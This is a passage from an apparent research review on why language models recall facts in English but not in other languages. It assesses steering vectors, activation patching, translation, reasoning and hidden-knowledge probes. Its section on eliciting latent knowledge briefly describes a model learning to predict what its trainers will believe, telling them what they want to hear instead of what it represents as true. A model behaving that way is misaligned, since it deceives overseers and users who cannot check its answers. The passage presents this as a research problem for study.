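| Persona prompt (Manev) | The country whose perspective to adopt | Gemma 3 12B, facts with differing answers | Not measured as accuracy | | A few sentences | Slight changes to ordinary facts |

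Some of these methods depend on information that a user may not have, such as the correct English name or a reliable translation. For the rest, net gains don't show how many failures each method fixed and how many correct answers it broke. A direct comparison would test every method on the same model, using questions it answers correctly in English but not in another language, and questions it already answers correctly in that other language. It should include a prompt with a few solved examples, which takes little effort and beat the vectors in the one study that compared them.

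## Do the gains come from stored knowledge or from new computation?

An intervention that changes a model's Chinese answer about Canada's capital from Toronto to Ottawa may have helped the model recall a fact stored in its weights, or it may have supplied the fact or made it easier to guess. The evidence for stored knowledge is strongest when the intervention cannot contain the answer, as with a single steering vector or an instruction to translate. Even then, answers to English questions often improve too, so overcoming a language barrier probably explains only part of the gain.

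### Four explanations for a corrected answer

When an intervention corrects an answer, it may have done any of the following:

- It reached a stored answer. The weights already linked Canada to Ottawa, and the intervention gave the model a better cue.
- It supplied part of the answer. Activations from an English run may already represent Ottawa, for example.
- It improved guessing or format. The model may have worked out that it should name a city, in Chinese, without knowing any more about Canada.
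- It let the model work the answer out. A model that never learned who built the Preconsa district can infer the company from the district's name.

Several of these can contribute to the same answer. It is more useful to ask what the intervention adds to the model's computation than whether an answer was "stored" or "computed", because a language model has no table of facts to consult. It produces every answer by multiplying vectors by weights, even when it answers at once.

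### When a model knows more than it states

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a formal definition of hidden knowledge. They start with a question, its correct answers (such as "NYC" and "New York City") and a set of plausible wrong ones. Any method of scoring answers then gets a knowledge score, which is the share of pairs in which the correct answer outranks the wrong one:

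$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and $S(q,a)$ is the score of $a$ as an answer to question $q$. Averaging $K_q$ over different phrasings of the question gives the score $K$ for the fact.

External scoring methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Internal methods can also use the vectors inside the model. A model has hidden knowledge of $n$ facts if an internal method $T$ beats every external method by more than a margin $\Delta$, which rules out chance differences:

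$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(f_i; T) > \max_{S \in \text{external}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(f_i; S) + \Delta$$

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 English questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. Their internal method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's vectors for a question and an answer to estimate whether the answer is right. They trained the probe on other questions.

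In one case, Gemma 2 9B had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how each method scored the two correct answers and the strongest of four wrong ones.

| Scoring method | Volvo Buses | Volvo | Strongest wrong answer | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer | about 0 | 0.012 | BMW, 0.761 | 3 of 8 |
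| Same, adjusted for length | 0.001 | 0.110 | BMW, 0.873 | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.980 | 0.926 | BMW Group, 0.980 | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | BMW Group, 0.065 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually have answered BMW, but the probe ranked the two correct answers highest. Across the three models, knowledge scores were on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences in ranking scores, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%, and the figure does not mean that 40% of the facts were hidden.

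On 7.2% of the questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Repeated sampling can therefore miss facts that the model represents in some form.

The probe has an easier task than the model, though, because it is given the answer. In the Volvo example, the answer shares a word with the question. The probe's training questions also covered the same four relations as the test, so it may have learned what a typical correct answer looks like. That advantage is probably limited, since the wrong answers were plausible according to the model.

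Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

The study did not compare languages, but its method could show where a Swahili answer goes wrong. If a probe ranked answers as accurately in Swahili as in English, but the model's own probabilities ranked them less accurately in Swahili, then the knowledge would be present during the Swahili run but fail to reach the output. If the probe also did worse in Swahili, then either recall failed earlier or the model never stored the fact.

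### A test for encoded facts

Calderon and colleagues use only a model's outputs to test whether it encodes a fact. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they give the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, about 116 words on average. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the text would stop just before the club's name. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the missing fact. It does each task eight times. It doesn't reason before responding, so that it has less chance to work out the answer.

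The researchers then apply two rules:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q} > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q} > 0.5$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses to $q$. The set $E_f$ contains the two tasks that come with the article's text. The set $Q_f$ contains four ordinary questions, of which two ask for the club and two ask for the band. Passing either task is enough for a fact to count as encoded, but the model has to pass all four questions to know it.

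GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all facts. In models built to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known. Of the facts that failed the encoding test, only 5% to 15% became known with thinking (the paper gives the upper end as 20% in another passage).

One would expect this contrast if thinking mainly helps a model find stored facts. Thinking also made repeated answers to the same question more consistently correct, so it did not just produce a wider variety of guesses.

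But encoded facts are probably easier than the others in many ways, so almost any kind of help might work better on them. The rule for knowing a fact is also strict. A model that can name the club but not the band counts as not knowing the fact, so thinking can "recover" a fact the model could already state in one direction. The 116 words of context could also help a model infer something it never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that were easy to guess.

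### Four tests for an intervention

The possible explanations for a corrected answer suggest four tests.

If the intervention contains the answer, a correct output shows only that the model can use the answer. Researchers can check for this by taking the intervention from a question with a different answer, or by using the same intervention for every question.

**Does it also work on facts the model lacks in English?** An intervention that connects a Swahili question to knowledge available in English should help mainly with facts the model gets right in English but wrong in Swahili. The invented model from earlier had 35 such facts, and it got another 25 wrong in both languages. If an intervention corrects 14 of the 35 (40%) and one of the 25 (4%), English knowledge is a good explanation for the gains. If it corrects 14 of the 35 and 10 of the 25 (40% of each), it probably helps with something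 more general.

Facts that the model gets wrong in both languages will usually be harder, so any intervention should produce some difference between the rates. A wrong English answer also does not prove that the model lacks the fact, as GPT-5's recall failures show. Giving the model the English article's text, as Calderon and colleagues do, would separate the facts it lacks from those it failed to state.

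Writing more before answering can itself improve recall, so a fair test of translation into English compares it with having the model write about as much in the language of the question.

One test is whether the method works without answer options on facts that were not used to train it. As in the fine-tuning studies, using new facts ensures that the model did not learn the answers during that training. Removing the options prevents it from merely recognizing the right answer. The model can still guess common answers, so a good test also includes facts whose answers are hard to guess.

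### How the interventions do on the tests

The table applies the tests to the main interventions. Few studies report results separately for facts that the model gets wrong in English, so the column for those facts often relies on whether answers to English questions improved.

| Intervention | Carries the answer? | Helps where English fails? | Better than equal computation without English? | Unseen facts, no options? |
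| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying English activations (Ravisankar and colleagues) | It can | Not tested | Not compared | No, multiple choice with a passage |
| Recall vector (Lu and colleagues) | No | English accuracy rises 11 points | Adds almost no computation | Yes |
| Translating into English (Diskind and colleagues) | Rarely | No gain on English questions | Yes, by 5.5 points on CLIKE and 3 on ECLeKTic | Yes |
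| Model picks the language after considering the fact's origin (Diskind and colleagues) | Rarely | English accuracy rises 9 points on CLIKE | Yes, by about 9 points on both tests | Yes |
| Adding the English name (Liu and colleagues) | Sometimes, as when a product's name includes its maker | Not reported | Adds a few tokens; a Japanese name gains at most 2 points | Yes |
| Reasoning in the question's language (Diskind and colleagues) | No | English accuracy rises 6 points on CLIKE | This is the comparison | Yes |
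| Reinforcement learning on multiple choice (von Rad and colleagues) | It can teach the training facts | English accuracy rises 3 to 11 points | Adds no computation at use | Yes, for most of the test facts |

No intervention has clear, favourable results on all four. Translation comes closest, but its success does not show how the model stores the fact.

### Copied activations and constant vectors

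Even when an experiment controls for the answer letter, a patch from the English run can contain the meaning of the answer. Ravisankar and colleagues call for work that separates shared meaning from a push towards the next token.

Zhou and colleagues moved vectors from an English model into a German one. A variation on their experiment could show whether such a vector carries the answer or only cues the German model to recall it. Suppose the English model had never learned the capital of France. If its vector for France still made the German model favour Paris, the capital would have to come from the German model's weights.

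A little algebra shows why a constant steering vector cannot carry a different answer for each question. If $h_q$ is the model's final vector for question $q$, and $u_a$ is the direction in which answer $a$ scores highest, then adding a vector $v$ changes the score to

$$u_a \cdot (h_q + v) = u_a \cdot h_q + u_a \cdot v$$

ignoring the usual rescaling. The added term $u_a \cdot v$ depends on the answer but not on the question. The vector can raise the score of "Buddhism" for every country, but it can't match Buddhism to Thailand and Islam to Indonesia. If researchers add the vector in an early layer, the later layers can respond to it differently for each question. The information about which religion belongs to which country still has to come from the prompt and the weights.

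However, the same vector can also carry information about what kind of answer is needed. Lu and colleagues found that their recall vector made the relation word, such as "religion", appear at the last position more often than five solved examples did. It also made the attention heads that matter for English recall more active. Both findings are consistent with better access to stored facts, but they could also result from the model recognising the task.

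Solved examples still gave higher accuracy than the vector, so they must do more than make the relation more prominent. One control would be to build a vector from examples with deliberately wrong answers of the right type. If this vector worked as well as the original, the original's main effect would be to identify the task. A second control would measure how often the steered model simply gives the most common answer for the relation.

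Liu and colleagues describe adding an English name to the prompt as a counterpart to these vectors. Unlike the vectors, though, the name changes with the question and identifies which country or person to look for. A gain from adding the name is therefore better evidence than a gain from a vector that the problem was linking names across languages.

### Translation, reasoning and training

In tests by Diskind and colleagues, translating into English and letting the model pick a language both improved results more than reasoning in the question's language did. Only the extra improvement can be credited to the change of language.

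When the model can choose its language, it correctly answers many questions that it gets wrong when asked directly in English. With 13 attempts in languages of its choice, it answered 59.3% of the ECLeKTic questions correctly, averaged over languages. It answered only 44.5% correctly when asked in English and replying directly, so at least 14.8 of the 59.3 percentage points must come from questions it got wrong in English. Letting it reason in English first raised its English score to 49.2%, which lowers that minimum to 10.1 points.

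Some of these extra answers are probably stored in the weights in another language, since ECLeKTic draws most of its facts from outside the English Wikipedia. Others may be facts the model would also have produced in English with more attempts. For English questions on CLIKE, reasoning only in English gave about two thirds of the gain from letting the model choose a language.

When a model reasons, it is especially hard to tell whether it found the answer or worked it out. Gekhman and colleagues took the lists of related facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning and found that, on EntityQuestions, they worked as well as the full reasoning and used far fewer tokens. The model had produced these facts without an outside source, so it had either recalled them from its weights or made them up.

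The list of earlier kings of Nepal may have cued a stored answer, or the model may have continued a sequence it had learned in order. Either way, it had to have learned something about Birendra. A fact such as the year someone entered a hall of fame leaves much less to work out, so a correct answer after meaningless filler is better evidence of recall.

Fine-tuning can teach a model the answers if the training text contains them. When Chua and colleagues trained models on mixed-language text about Harry Potter, scores on their quiz generally rose, but this gain is weaker evidence of better access to stored knowledge than the gain from training on general text. Better free recall of new facts after reinforcement learning is stronger evidence, although much of that gain can come from answering in the right format. To control for the role of language, researchers could give a model the same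 amount of training in English alone and then ask it the questions in Swahili.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. It matters for AI safety because people may come to rely on models for answers they cannot check. If trainers reward answers that look right to them, a model can learn to predict what the trainers will believe. On easy questions this gives the same answers as honest reporting, so the trainers cannot tell which the model has learned.

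Probes have a similar weakness. Many earlier studies trained them to classify single statements as true or false, but Gekhman and colleagues point out that such a probe could succeed by detecting the model's uncertainty. A model can represent that an answer is doubtful without encoding the right one, so their definition of knowledge compares all the candidate answers to a question with one another.

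When a model answers a question wrongly in Swahili but correctly in English, the English answer is evidence that the same weights contain the fact. Researchers usually lack such evidence when they test whether a method recovers stored knowledge. Here, they could develop a method using only Swahili questions and then check whether it produces the model's English answers.

Including questions the model gets wrong in English would make the check stricter. Suppose a model consistently answers in English that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and gives some other wrong city in Swahili. A method that reaches the knowledge behind the English answer should change the Swahili answer to Sydney. If the Swahili answer becomes Canberra, it must have come from somewhere else, such as a separate Swahili association or a lucky guess. A method could pass this test by making the model less accurate, as steering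 towards English sometimes did for the largest Qwen model that Lim and colleagues tested.

The check is limited because an English answer is also just an output, and Calderon and colleagues show that models often fail to state facts they encode. A model that fails in Swahili also usually has no incentive to mislead anyone, so a method that closes language gaps might not help with a model that has learned to tell its trainers what they want to hear.

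### One fact or several?

Even if an intervention clearly draws on the weights, it may not show how the model stores the fact. The model may store it once, with the Swahili question being a poor cue for it, or store a separate association for each language, with the Swahili one weak or missing. Asking in English would get the right answer in both cases, so the success of translation does not show which is true.

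Piratla and colleagues offer some evidence that a fact is stored once and shared across languages. They argue that if knowledge were confined to Hindi, a model asked in Hebrew when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti began should guess almost any year, but its answers centre on the year it gives in Hindi. Agreement between languages also rises with the model's confidence in the source language, and the gap between languages nearly disappears when that confidence is high.

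However, separate associations could produce much the same pattern. A model might loosely associate the organisation with the late twentieth century in Hebrew, and its answers would then spread around the right period. Facts that a model answers with high confidence in Hindi are also more likely to appear in text in other languages, so it may have learned them more than once.

A better example from the same paper is the question of which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh. Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, but the model answered correctly in almost every language. A model is unlikely to have learned a separate association in a language where it never saw the name. If it reasoned before answering, though, it may have translated the question into English or Hindi first. More broadly, the number of languages in which a name appeared did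 not predict the number in which the model answered correctly.

There is also evidence that models store some facts separately in each language. When Ifergan and colleagues planted a false answer in one language, it seldom appeared in another with a different script. Liu and colleagues found a small number of facts that models recalled in two languages even though the models could not translate either name in the fact from one language to the other. They suggest that the models may have memorised these facts separately in each language.

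Some facts may be shared between languages and others stored separately, and the split may differ between models. Even within one language, whether a model recalls a fact can depend on how the question is worded. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the encoded facts when Calderon and colleagues asked in the order of the original text, and 74% when they reversed the order. With thinking, that gap fell from nine points to two. When given answer options, most of the models did at least as well on the reversed questions. A Swahili question could similarly be a poor cue, but the comparison is loose because the names change as well as the wording.

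Combining knowledge editing with steering would give a more direct answer. Suppose a model names Ottawa as the capital of Canada in English but Toronto in Chinese, and a steering vector changes the Chinese answer to Ottawa. Researchers could edit the model so that its English answer becomes Sydney, confirm that its unsteered Chinese answer is still Toronto, and then add the same vector. If the steered Chinese answer is now Sydney, the vector draws on the association behind the English answer. If it is still Ottawa, the vector probably strengthens a separate Chinese association, unless the edit changed only how the model words its English answer.

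Invented facts, like those Gaber and colleagues used, would remove that last doubt. A model that had read about the made-up company Cultramive only in English could have no separate Arabic association for it. If a constant vector then let the model answer Arabic questions about many such companies with different products, the vector would have to be giving the model access to facts it had learned in English.
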